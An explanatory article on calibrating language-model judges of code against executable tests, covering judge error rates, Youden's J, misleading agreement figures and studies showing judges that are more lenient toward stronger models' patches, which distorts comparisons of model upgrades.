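# Calibrating language-model judges against executable tests, and reading small score gaps between models

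## What does it mean to calibrate a judge against executable tests?

Developers and outside evaluators of language models need to know how often a model's work is correct. For much of that work, no program can check the answer, so evaluators use a second language model as a judge. The judge reads the task and the output and gives a verdict without running anything. Judges make mistakes, often in the same direction, so a judge's score can be several points too high or too low, and further judging will not correct the error.

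Calibrating a judge against executable tests means comparing its verdicts with the test results to measure its error rates, then using those rates to correct its scores. Many programming tasks come with such tests, which run the model's code and report pass or fail.

### What a judge does, and why evaluators use one

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of judges in software engineering, sorts judging by the number of candidates the judge is given: one, two, or a longer list to rank. With one candidate, the judge may simply accept or reject it, or may give it a score, usually using a rubric that spells out what an output must contain to reach each level. For example, *Dockerless* (2026) describes a judge that scores code changes from 0 to 1. An evaluator can turn such a score into a verdict by choosing a threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer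 wrong outputs but rejects more correct ones.

When a judge is given two candidates, it picks the better one, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Accept-or-reject verdicts are the simplest case statistically. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that win rates have the same form of bias as these verdicts, except that the share of pairs in which people prefer the first answer replaces the share of correct outputs.

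Some tasks could hardly have an executable test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of research reports, where experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive. For such material, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends judges with detailed rubrics. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

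In programming, the reason is more often cost. Testing a change to a real software project requires an environment, which *Dockerless* describes as a container image with the right version of every library, a curated set of tests and a working program to run them. Building these for each project is prohibitively expensive at scale, and many codebases have no usable tests. Existing tests also don't always run on other infrastructure. The research group Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 *SWE-bench Verified* tasks that it validated on its own infrastructure, according to its page on those evaluations.

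A judge does not need the equipment for running tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes methods that do not run the code as easy to operate but sometimes less reliable, since they can respond to the code's style instead of its function.

Calibrating a judge against executable tests is worthwhile when the tests cover only some of the tasks. If every task had tests, an evaluator would have little need for the judge's opinion on correctness. A company might have tests for 300 programming tasks and none for the 5,000 requests its customers sent last month. It can learn how the judge errs by comparing the judge's verdicts with the test results on the 300 tasks, but it is harder to establish whether the judge errs in the same way on the 5,000 requests.

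### A tested task

The first problem in OpenAI's *HumanEval* dataset shows what an executable test adds to reading the code. The model receives a description and the opening lines of a Python function, `has_close_elements`, which must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The description includes two examples. The answer is False for `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` with a threshold of 0.5, and True for `[1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0]` with a threshold of 0.3.

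Suppose a model writes a function that compares each number in a list with the next one. The code is short and tidy, and it gives the right answer on both worked examples, since 2.8 and 3.0 are adjacent. But it is wrong, because the two closest numbers in a list may not be next to each other.

The function passes five of the problem's seven tests, but one failure is enough for the whole output to count as incorrect. The third test uses the list 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 with a threshold of 0.95. The answer should be True because 5.9 and 5.0 are only 0.9 apart, but the function returns False because 4.0 is between them in the list. It fails the fifth test, where 2.0 appears twice in non-adjacent positions, for the same reason.

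If the model had sorted the list before comparing neighbours, the function would have passed all seven tests. The two versions differ by one line, and a judge has to detect from the text alone that it is missing. The sorted version also looks quite different from the reference solution, which compares every pair, so checking similarity to a reference would be a poor substitute for running the code.

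*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests for its problem.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, selected after professional developers screened a larger set for unfair tests and vague descriptions. For each issue, the model must change the project's code. The change counts as correct only if the tests tied to the issue now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

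Both sets have become less useful for measuring the newest models. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists HumanEval's public tests among the benchmark's weaknesses because models may have trained on them. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores because some tests reject correct solutions and all the leading models it examined had seen at least some of the problems or fixes in training (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

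Researchers still check judges on SWE-bench Verified. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared three judges' verdicts with test results on 250 of its issues. A judge trained on the published fixes may do better on these issues than it would on code it had not seen.

### From verdicts to error rates

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues gave each judge a description of a function and a candidate implementation, without a reference solution, and asked whether the candidate was correct. They then ran the candidate against its tests. A judge was wrong whenever it accepted a candidate that failed a test. They did this for 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions.

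Outputs that have both a judge's verdict and a test result form a calibration set. In much of the statistical literature, people supply the reference labels instead of tests, but the formulas are the same. Once the environment works, tests can label thousands of outputs with little extra effort. Tests have faults too, but for now it is simplest to treat their results as the truth.

In machine learning, "calibration" can also mean that a model's stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. An evaluator can calibrate a judge against tests the way a technician checks a scale against known weights, even if the judge only accepts or rejects and gives no probabilities.

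A model's solve rate is the share of tasks it gets right according to the tests. Its judged rate is the share of its outputs that the judge accepts, which can differ from the solve rate. For example, if model A solves 60% of its tasks and the judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, the expected counts over 1,000 tasks are as follows.

| | Correct (passes the tests) | Incorrect (fails the tests) | Total |
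|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 540 (sensitivity: 90%) | 120 (false acceptance rate: 30%) | 660 |
| **Judge rejects** | 60 (10%) | 280 (specificity: 70%) | 340 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, here 540 of 600. Specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that the judge rejects, here 280 of 400. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the judge accepts, here 120 of 400, and equals one minus specificity.

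Each of these rates is calculated within a column of the table. Calculating within a row instead shows how often a given verdict is right, which depends on the model under evaluation. Of A's 660 accepted outputs, 120 are wrong, or 18%. If the same judge assessed a model that solves only 20% of the tasks, it would accept 180 correct and 240 incorrect outputs, so 57% of its acceptances would be wrong even though its sensitivity and specificity were unchanged. Simple agreement with the tests also depends on the model, at 82% for A and 74% for the weaker model, so an agreement figure reported alone partly reflects which models were tested.

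Youden's J combines the two column rates into one number by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one. The judge in the example has a J of 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. Fiedler traces the index to work by Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950.

A J of 0 means that the judge accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything. Such a judge has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, and it scores every model at 100%.

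### What the judged rate measures

The judge's acceptances come from two sources. Some are correct outputs that it recognised, and the others are incorrect outputs that it let through. In terms of rates:

judged rate = sensitivity × solve rate + false acceptance rate × (1 − solve rate)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the solve rate gives:

judged rate = false acceptance rate + (sensitivity − false acceptance rate) × solve rate

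Because the false acceptance rate is one minus specificity, the expression in brackets equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is J. Hence:

**judged rate = false acceptance rate + J × solve rate**

For model A this gives 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.66, so the judge scores the model at 66% when it solves 60%. (J and A's solve rate are both 0.60 by coincidence.) *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this identity the classical misclassification relationship. One common correction method is based on solving it for the solve rate.

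According to the identity, the judged rate rises in a straight line from 30% for a model that solved nothing to 90% for one that solved everything. Differences between models therefore shrink to 60% of their true size, so a true gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 6, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Evaluators have to check that condition for each comparison.

A lenient judge can also understate a model's solve rate. Lee and colleagues use the same error rates as this example and show that the bias changes sign at a solve rate of 75%. There, the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the 75% that are correct and wrongly accepts 30% of the 25% that are incorrect, and the errors cancel because each comes to 7.5% of all tasks. The judged rate is too high below a 75% solve rate and too low above it, so a model that solves 85% of its tasks would receive 81%. A judged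 rate may therefore match the solve rate for one model and be wrong for the next, so a single match is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

### Chance error and systematic error

The 66% is a long-run average. In an evaluation with 100 tasks, A's judged rate could easily come out at 61% or 71%. The result depends on which tasks are sampled, and the model may answer the same task differently on a second attempt, just as the judge may give the same output a different verdict. This chance error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because lucky and unlucky cases increasingly offset one another.

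The six-point gap between 66% and 60% is systematic error. It arises because the judge tends to accept wrong outputs more often than it rejects right ones, so grading more tasks does not remove it. Asking the judge several times about each output does not remove it either, since repetition averages out only the part of the verdict that varies between runs.

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A 95% interval is a range around the estimate, usually extending about two standard errors to each side. If the measurement were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

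Suppose A's judged rate is 66% in each of three evaluations of different sizes, with tasks drawn independently. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points and the 95% interval is about 57% to 75%, which includes the true solve rate of 60%. With 1,000 tasks, the interval is 63% to 69%, which excludes the true rate. With 10,000 tasks, it is 65% to 67%.

These intervals correctly describe how often the judge accepts A's outputs, and the largest evaluation estimates that rate most precisely. But the solve rate is a different quantity, and collecting more verdicts doesn't bring the estimate closer to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals and, separately, to check the grader for bias. An evaluator who reported an interval without checking for bias could publish 66%, plus or minus one point,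 for a model that solves 60% of its tasks.

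## How often do judges disagree with the tests?

Recent judges of code disagree with the tests mostly by rejecting correct programs. In two studies from November 2026, most judges accepted fewer than 4% of wrong programs, but two of them rejected more than half of the correct ones. Older judges often made both errors, and at least one newer judge was lenient on a different kind of work. A judge's false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects, which equals one minus its sensitivity.

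### Judges from before 2025

The eight judges that Crupi and colleagues tested are all from before 2025, so their error rates are outdated. The study is still useful for its analysis of why verdicts go wrong.

Its problems came from CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions with tests. The team first removed problems with unreliable tests, which the reference solution failed or which an empty function or one that returned a fixed value passed. This left 184 Java and 190 Python problems. The judges assessed the human-written reference solutions and solutions that the same eight models had written.

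OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. It accepted 72% of the Java functions that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed, which gives a Youden's J of 0.22. On Python it accepted 46% of passing functions and 35% of failing ones, for a J of 0.11, so it was stricter but even less informative. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82% of passing Java functions and 79% of failing ones.

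The prompt made little difference. The team tried asking for a verdict with a rationale, asking for a verdict alone, and using two prompts that had the judge reason in steps first. GPT-4-turbo's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, stayed between 0.15 and 0.21 on Java and between 0.05 and 0.11 on Python.

To find the causes, the team read 15 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong rejections from each judge. In 37% of the wrong acceptances, the judge had overlooked a bug, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, the judge lacked the context to tell that the function needed particular objects from the surrounding project, and a more capable judge would lack it too. In another 27%, the description was ambiguous.

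In a third of the wrong rejections, the judge criticised statements that the function didn't contain, or reported that features were missing when they were there. In another 19% it misunderstood the code. In a few cases the judge was right, and a faulty function had passed the tests. These figures combine all eight judges, most of them weaker than GPT-4-turbo, so they may not represent its errors well.

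### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only correct programs to judge. The programs came from HumanEval, from a set of short Python tasks called Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), and from QuixBugs, a set of 40 small algorithms. These results, too, are for older models.

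GPT-4o accepted 52% of the correct HumanEval solutions when the prompt asked only for a verdict. It accepted 22% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 11% when the prompt asked for both an explanation and a fix. The other two judges' acceptance rates changed less. Two other prompts raised GPT-4o's rate to 72% and 85%. One had it list the task's requirements and then check each one, and the other had it describe what the code did and compare that with the task.

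The results for the alternative prompts are hard to interpret because the sample contained no wrong programs. A judge that accepted everything would have had a perfect score, so the prompts may have made GPT-4o more lenient without making it better at finding bugs.

Jin and Chen's next study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), paired each correct program with a buggy version and tested five judges, two of which, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix raised its false rejection rate on HumanEval from 26% to 73% and lowered its false acceptance rate from 2.4% to zero, so its J fell from 0.71 to 0.27. The same request raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate from 26% to 36% and lowered its false acceptance rate from 2.4% to 0.6%.

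The effect varied. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation lowered its false rejection rate on HumanEval from 36% to 31% but raised its false acceptance rate from 7% to 15%. The baselines also differed between studies. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval solutions in the 2025 study and 26% in the 2026 study.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that judges gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. Nearly half claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. 14% relied on requirements that the task didn't state, and 12% misread the task. Another 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". A claimed logic error is the judge's mistake only if the program really is correct.

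### The same study with checked labels

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag reused the original programs and prompts and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks.

The labels had serious faults. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP pairs came from 91 distinct tasks, and eight "correct" programs that failed stronger tests appeared 46 times in those pairs. Another 17 "correct" HumanEval programs failed stronger tests. The labels also erred in the other direction, since at least 28 "buggy" MBPP programs differed from an apparently correct one only in indentation, which the prompt told judges to ignore.

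Farrag excluded programs whose labels the tests did not confirm, which left 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. A further search found that 79 of the "correct" programs failed on valid inputs. Removing these and restoring programs that the tests had wrongly excluded gave the adjudicated labels in the last row below.

| Judges and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explain and fix |
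|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five judges, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six judges, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six judges, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six judges, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop, from 42% to 15%, occurs when the judges change. The first two rows use the same programs and labels, but the sampling settings and system prompt also changed. Better labels account for much of the remaining drop. On MBPP alone, the audit lowered the newer judges' verdict-only rate from 20% to 12%.

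The prompt effect had the same direction as in the original study. All six judges rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain and fix, and the relative increase was similar, at about 1.4 times. The absolute increase was much smaller, at 5.4 points on the audited labels (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7) and 2.2 points on the adjudicated ones, compared with 18.8 points in the original study.

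Many of the rejections counted as false were correct. Farrag found 39 defective programs by examining the judges' rejections, and in 29 of them at least one judge had already named the defect. But the search concentrated on rejected programs, so defects may remain in programs that every judge accepted, and the 3.7% may be slightly too low. That figure also depends on whether a program that fails only at a numeric limit, for example through integer overflow, counts as wrong. Treating such programs as correct raises the two adjudicated rates to 5.0% and 8.7%.

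With the adjudicated labels, the judges accepted about 1% of buggy programs under both prompts, so the longer prompt, which also asks for fixes, caught hardly any extra bugs. With the original labels and weighting, the same judges appeared to accept 6.8% of buggy programs under the verdict-only prompt, which suggests that label errors explain much of that figure. The fixes may be useful to a developer, since 93% of those for buggy programs passed the tests, but an evaluator who needs only a verdict gains little from asking for them.

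The averages hide large differences between judges. On the audited labels with the verdict-only prompt, GPT-6 Luna rejected 25% of correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 2%. Stronger models did better than weaker ones from the same family. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 4% and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 19%.

A judge may still be too strict even when it can run code. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to execute the HumanEval programs. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. When it ran anything, it almost always ran its own rewrite of the program, which could not show whether the original was faulty.

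Jin and Chen proposed a filter that uses execution in a more disciplined way. It runs both the original program and the judge's fix, and reverses a rejection if the two behave alike or if only the fix fails. The filter cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16%. In the replication, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs. It needs some tests to run the code against, so it is of little use on tasks without tests.

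### Judges of hardware code

The second study from November 2026, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), found the same imbalance in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It tested 12 judges on 114 pairs of short designs, each with one correct and one buggy version. Of the buggy versions, 97 were real failures by language models, and engineers wrote the other 17. A simulator confirmed the labels. Each judge saw the specification and one version at a time, and returned a verdict followed by a short reason.

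Across all 12 judges, the false rejection rate was 24% and the false acceptance rate was 4%. The results for five of them show the range:

| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 0.33 |

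Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, was the only judge that accepted more than 3.5% of buggy designs. Judges rejected correct designs for reasons similar to those in the Python studies. They misapplied rules of the language, or demanded a particular timing or reset style that the specification didn't mention.

Wrong labels affected the results here too. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and removed six in which the "buggy" design failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six had produced half of the apparent false acceptances.

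Most of these errors are systematic, since judges rarely changed their verdicts when asked again. When Mahmud asked three judges for five verdicts on each design, each judge's five verdicts agreed on at least 93% of designs, and taking the majority left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Farrag likewise found that only 2.6% of verdicts changed when a judge received the same request twice.

### Why some judges look strict and others lenient

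At least one recent judge was lenient. In an experiment in *Verus-SpecGym*, a benchmark from May 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 527 formal specifications (precise, machine-readable statements of what a program must do) and then judged them. Test cases showed which were wrong. The judge rejected only 26 of the 336 correct specifications (8%) but accepted 49 of the 191 wrong ones (26%). It may have been lenient partly because it was judging its own work.

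Results differ between studies partly because the wrong outputs come from different sources. Researchers often create them by planting a bug in correct code, for instance by swapping an operator. Crupi and colleagues planted one in each of 332 functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted. Both judges then rejected at least 88% of the altered versions, although GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the planted bugs were all in functions the judges had already assessed correctly.

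Mahmud made a cleaner comparison by testing judges on planted bugs and real model failures from the same 42 designs. The judges missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. A plausible reason is that a planted bug is often a single odd-looking symbol, while a model's own mistake looks more like correct code. Most of the buggy programs in Farrag's study contained planted bugs, so its false acceptance rate of about 1% is probably too low for judges checking real model failures. All these programs were also short, and patches to whole software projects may be harder to judge.

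The prompt's instructions and their order also affect accuracy. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first. Asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average for three weaker judges. Telling them to trace the logic step by step, while still giving the verdict first, did not help. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections.

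This may explain why explanations seem harmful in one study and helpful in another. Jin and Chen's explain-and-fix prompt also puts the verdict first. Unless the model reasons privately before answering, its explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. But the request for faults and fixes may still bias the model toward finding a fault.

A judge may also measure something different from the tests. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score code completions for relevance and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Across 450 completions, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The two differed by more than two points in 50 cases. The judge's score was too high in 31 of these, and 19 of those 31 were plausible completions with subtle logic errors.

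Despite that validation, the scores were not a good guide to correctness. The judge gave Mistral Medium 3.5 a 9.2 and GPT-5.5 a 6.1, but Mistral Medium 3.5 passed the tests on 32% of attempts and GPT-5.5 on 44%. In C#, Mistral Medium 3.5 passed no tests and still averaged 9.3. Those completions also had no measured similarity to the reference code, so there may have been a fault in producing or extracting them, but the judge's scores did not reflect the problem.

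Finally, the mix of correct and incorrect outputs determines whether a judge's errors are mostly false rejections or false acceptances. The human-written solutions in Crupi and colleagues' study had all passed their tests, so a judge's only possible error was to reject correct code. GPT-4-turbo's acceptance rate for the Java solutions was 47 points below their pass rate. For code by the eight models, much of which failed, its acceptance rate was 19 to 41 points above the pass rate.

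Even a strict judge can overstate the solve rate of a weak model. At the average error rates in Mahmud's study, a model that solves 60% of its tasks would be judged to solve 47%, but one that solves 10% would be judged to solve 11.5%.

### Why overall agreement misleads

The judge in *Verus-SpecGym* agreed with the test cases on 452 of 527 specifications (86%), but it accepted a quarter of the incorrect ones. Overall agreement was high because 64% of the specifications were correct, and the judge accepted 92% of those.

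In the following table, this judge's error rates stay fixed and only the share of correct outputs changes. The last column gives the agreement of a judge that accepts everything.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Agreement, judge with 26% false acceptance | Agreement, judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 64% | 86% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 91% | 95% |

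When 90% of the outputs are correct, the two judges agree with the tests equally often, although one of them accepts every output. At 95%, the judge that accepts everything agrees more often. Agreement on a set of easy tasks is therefore almost no evidence that a judge can detect wrong answers.

Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs removes this distortion, but the agreement rate still combines the two kinds of error. On Mahmud's balanced set, GPT-4.1 agreed with the simulator on 70% of designs and Llama 3.3 70B on 66%, but their false acceptance rates were 2% and 26%, respectively.

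The F1 score, another common summary, has a similar weakness. When the aim is to find correct outputs, it combines sensitivity with the share of accepted outputs that are correct. If 80% of the outputs are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.89. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 for models judging code against execution results.

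## Does a judge favour some models' code over others'?

Judges often favour some models' code. Li had three recent judges assess patches (proposed code changes) from 35 coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code through a surrounding program. All three accepted failed patches more often when a stronger model had written them, even among patches for the same issue. Unequal errors like these distort a comparison of models more than frequent errors do.

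### Why unequal errors matter more than frequent ones

Suppose that model B, like model A in the earlier example, solves 60% of its tasks. The judge accepts 90% of each model's correct outputs, but accepts 40% of B's incorrect outputs and only 30% of A's. Over 1,000 tasks, it accepts 540 correct and 160 incorrect outputs from B. B's judged rate is 70% and A's is 66%, although both models solve the same share of tasks.

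More tasks make this worse. With 10,000 independently drawn tasks for each model, the standard error of the gap is about 0.7 points, so B's lead of 4 points would look conclusive.

A much less accurate judge could compare the two models fairly. If a judge accepted 70% of every model's correct outputs and 50% of every model's incorrect ones, its Youden's J would be only 0.2, but it would give both A and B 62% and correctly report a tie. However, it would shrink true gaps to a fifth of their size, so an evaluator would need many more tasks to detect them.

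### Two sources of error in a comparison

Li splits the judged gap between an old and a new version of a model into two parts, using an identity that goes back to Bross's work on misclassification in 1954. If the judge has the same error rates for both versions, the judged gap is J times the true gap, as before. If the rates differ, the judge also accepts more or fewer of the new version's correct outputs than it would have accepted from the old version, and likewise for the incorrect outputs. Adding these extra acceptances gives:

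**judged gap = J × true gap + change in sensitivity × new solve rate + change in false acceptance rate × (1 − new solve rate)**

Here J is the old version's value, and each change is the new version's rate minus the old version's. If A is the old version and B is the new one, the true gap and the change in sensitivity are both zero, so the 4-point lead comes from the last term, 0.10 × 0.40.

The first term only shrinks the true gap and can't put the worse model ahead as long as J is positive. The other two terms can favour either model and can be large even when the true gap is small, so unequal error is most likely to misrank models that are close. If B solved only 56% of its tasks, it would receive 68% and beat A. At 52%, it would receive 66% and tie with A, which is 8 points better. But if B solved 30%, it would receive 55%, and the judge would rank the two correctly.

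A judge's error rate can differ between two models for two reasons. One is the mix of tasks. If model A mostly fails tasks where bugs are easy to spot and model B mostly fails tasks where they are subtle, the judge will accept a larger share of B's failures even if it treats the two models alike on every task. The other is model-dependent judge error, where the judge's error rate depends on which model wrote the output, even for the same task and test result. To separate the two, a researcher needs outputs from many models on the same tasks.

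### Judge errors on 35 coding agents

Li's 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified all use mini-SWE-agent, a small program that lets a language model work on a software project by running shell commands. The submissions differ mainly in the model and its settings. They solved between 20% and 78% of the 250 issues that Li selected.

Each judge read the project's name, the issue and the patch, then gave a verdict. All three judges returned verdicts on 8,743 patches. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through because of an outage, but its partial results also show error that varies with the model that wrote the patch.

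| Judge | Median false acceptance | Range across the 35 submissions | Median false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 7.5–95% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 9.5–90% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 2–69% | 22% |

These judges were far more lenient than most of those in the two November studies. A patch to a large project is harder to assess than a short function, and the judges saw nothing of the project beyond the patch. The wrong patches were also real mistakes by models, which judges miss more often than planted bugs.

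To test whether a judge's verdicts depended on which model wrote the patch, Li grouped the patches by issue and test result. Suppose ten patches for one issue failed the tests and a judge accepted four of them. If the judge's errors depended only on the issue, any four of the ten would have been equally likely to be accepted. Li therefore shuffled the verdicts at random within each group, measured how much the acceptance rate varied between models, and repeated this 9,999 times. For each judge, the real acceptance rates varied more between models than they did in any shuffle.

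The judges were more lenient towards stronger models. Li compared how often a judge accepted each model's failed patches with how often it accepted other models' failed patches for the same issues. The rank correlation between this difference and the model's solve rate averaged 0.82 over the three judges. With issues matched this way, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the models than for the weaker half. For a model that fails 30% of its tasks, a false acceptance rate 25 points higher adds 7.5 points to the judged rate.

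The judges also accepted more of the stronger models' correct patches, but false acceptance rose faster. They were therefore worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect patches when the patches came from stronger models. The rank correlation between solve rate and J, on the same like-for-like basis, was −0.75.

Two artefacts could have produced this pattern. Some submissions included empty patches, which every judge rejected, but the correlation is still 0.78 without them. The tests may also be wrong more often about strong models' patches. Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, the maintainers' own fix and tests and had it review a sample of patches. It disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that at least two judges had accepted, so some of the false acceptances may be faults in the tests. But the disputed share did not rise with the solve rate of the model that wrote the patch.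 GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and the human review Li prepared has produced no labels yet.

After seeing these results, Li repeated the analysis on eight submissions that use OpenHands, a different coding program. The correlation between solve rate and false acceptance was higher, at 0.94. Only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight models would give a correlation that strong in either direction. The pattern therefore extends beyond mini-SWE-agent, but the follow-up used the same 250 issues and the same judges, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds on other tasks.

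### Why stronger models' failures might be more convincing

The obvious explanation is that strong models fail by a smaller margin, so their failed patches look more like correct ones. Li tested a related prediction, that judges would more often accept a failed patch if many other models had solved the same issue. Instead, judges were 38 to 48 points less likely to accept a failed patch for an issue that all the other models had solved than for one that none had solved. Li found the reverse pattern among web-browsing agents. This evidence doesn't rule out near misses, because the number of other models that solved an issue is a property of the issue and is weak evidence of how close a particular patch came.

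Coding agents usually finish with a message describing what they did, which might also persuade the judge to accept their work. Li's main experiment left this message out. A separate randomised experiment covered 2,100 patches from 21 of the submissions. Judges saw a patch alone, with the agent's own final message, or with the same agent's message about an unrelated issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The message therefore had little effect on average, though smaller effects or effects for particular agents remain possible.

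Near misses may deserve partial credit when an evaluator is measuring code quality. But they fail the tests, so accepting them is an error when estimating the solve rate, whatever the judge's reason. A judge that accepts more near misses from strong models than from weak ones will overstate the strong models' solve rates by more.

### Effects on decisions about upgrades

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version is better than the current one. Before collecting any SWE-bench verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions among the 35 submissions. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the other eight differed in reasoning effort, mini-SWE-agent version or model variant. On the tests, nine of the 20 newer versions scored higher by a margin whose 95% interval excluded zero. The other 11 comparisons were inconclusive.

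Unequal error rates had a detectable effect in 32 of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs, each with three judges). To see how often chance and the mix of tasks alone would produce such an effect, Li simulated judges with equal error rates across models by shuffling each judge's verdicts between models within the same issue and test result. Only about 1% of the simulated comparisons showed the effect.

The two parts of the comparison error partly cancelled. On average, unequal error added 6.8 points to the newer version's judged lead, and shrinkage of the true gap removed about 4. The judges therefore overstated the newer version's lead by 2.8 points on average, and the largest error in a single comparison was 11.6 points.

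In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's interval indicated a real upgrade while the interval from the tests included zero. The clearest case was a change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the same model with higher reasoning effort and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent. The tests showed a change of −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The change was +8.0 (2.0 to 14.4) with GPT-5 mini as the judge and +9.6 (3.2 to 16.0) with GPT-6 Sol. For the upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5, the tests showed a change of +4.0 points (−1.2 to +8.9), while all three judges' scores indicated an improvement of 10 to 16 points.

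These eight upgrades may still have been improvements. In six of them, the newer version solved more issues, but by too little to rule out chance. The judges gave developers more confidence than the tests could support, but they never rated a newer version significantly worse when the tests showed it was significantly better.

The judges and the tests led to different decisions in 11 of 60 comparisons (18%), including three in which the judges missed a real improvement. Li's simulated judges, which were equally inaccurate but treated all models alike, would have disagreed with the tests in about 33%. The real judges' error did depend on the model, but this did not make wrong decisions more frequent than in the simulation.

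The likely reason is that these judges have very low J values, with medians of 0.19 to 0.38 across the version pairs. If its error rates were the same for both versions, such a judge would shrink a true gap of 10 points to between 2 and 4, which is too small to detect with 250 issues, so it would miss many real upgrades. The actual judges were more lenient towards the newer and usually stronger version. This widened the measured gap again and let them detect more of the real upgrades, but it also produced false confidence where the true gap was close to zero.

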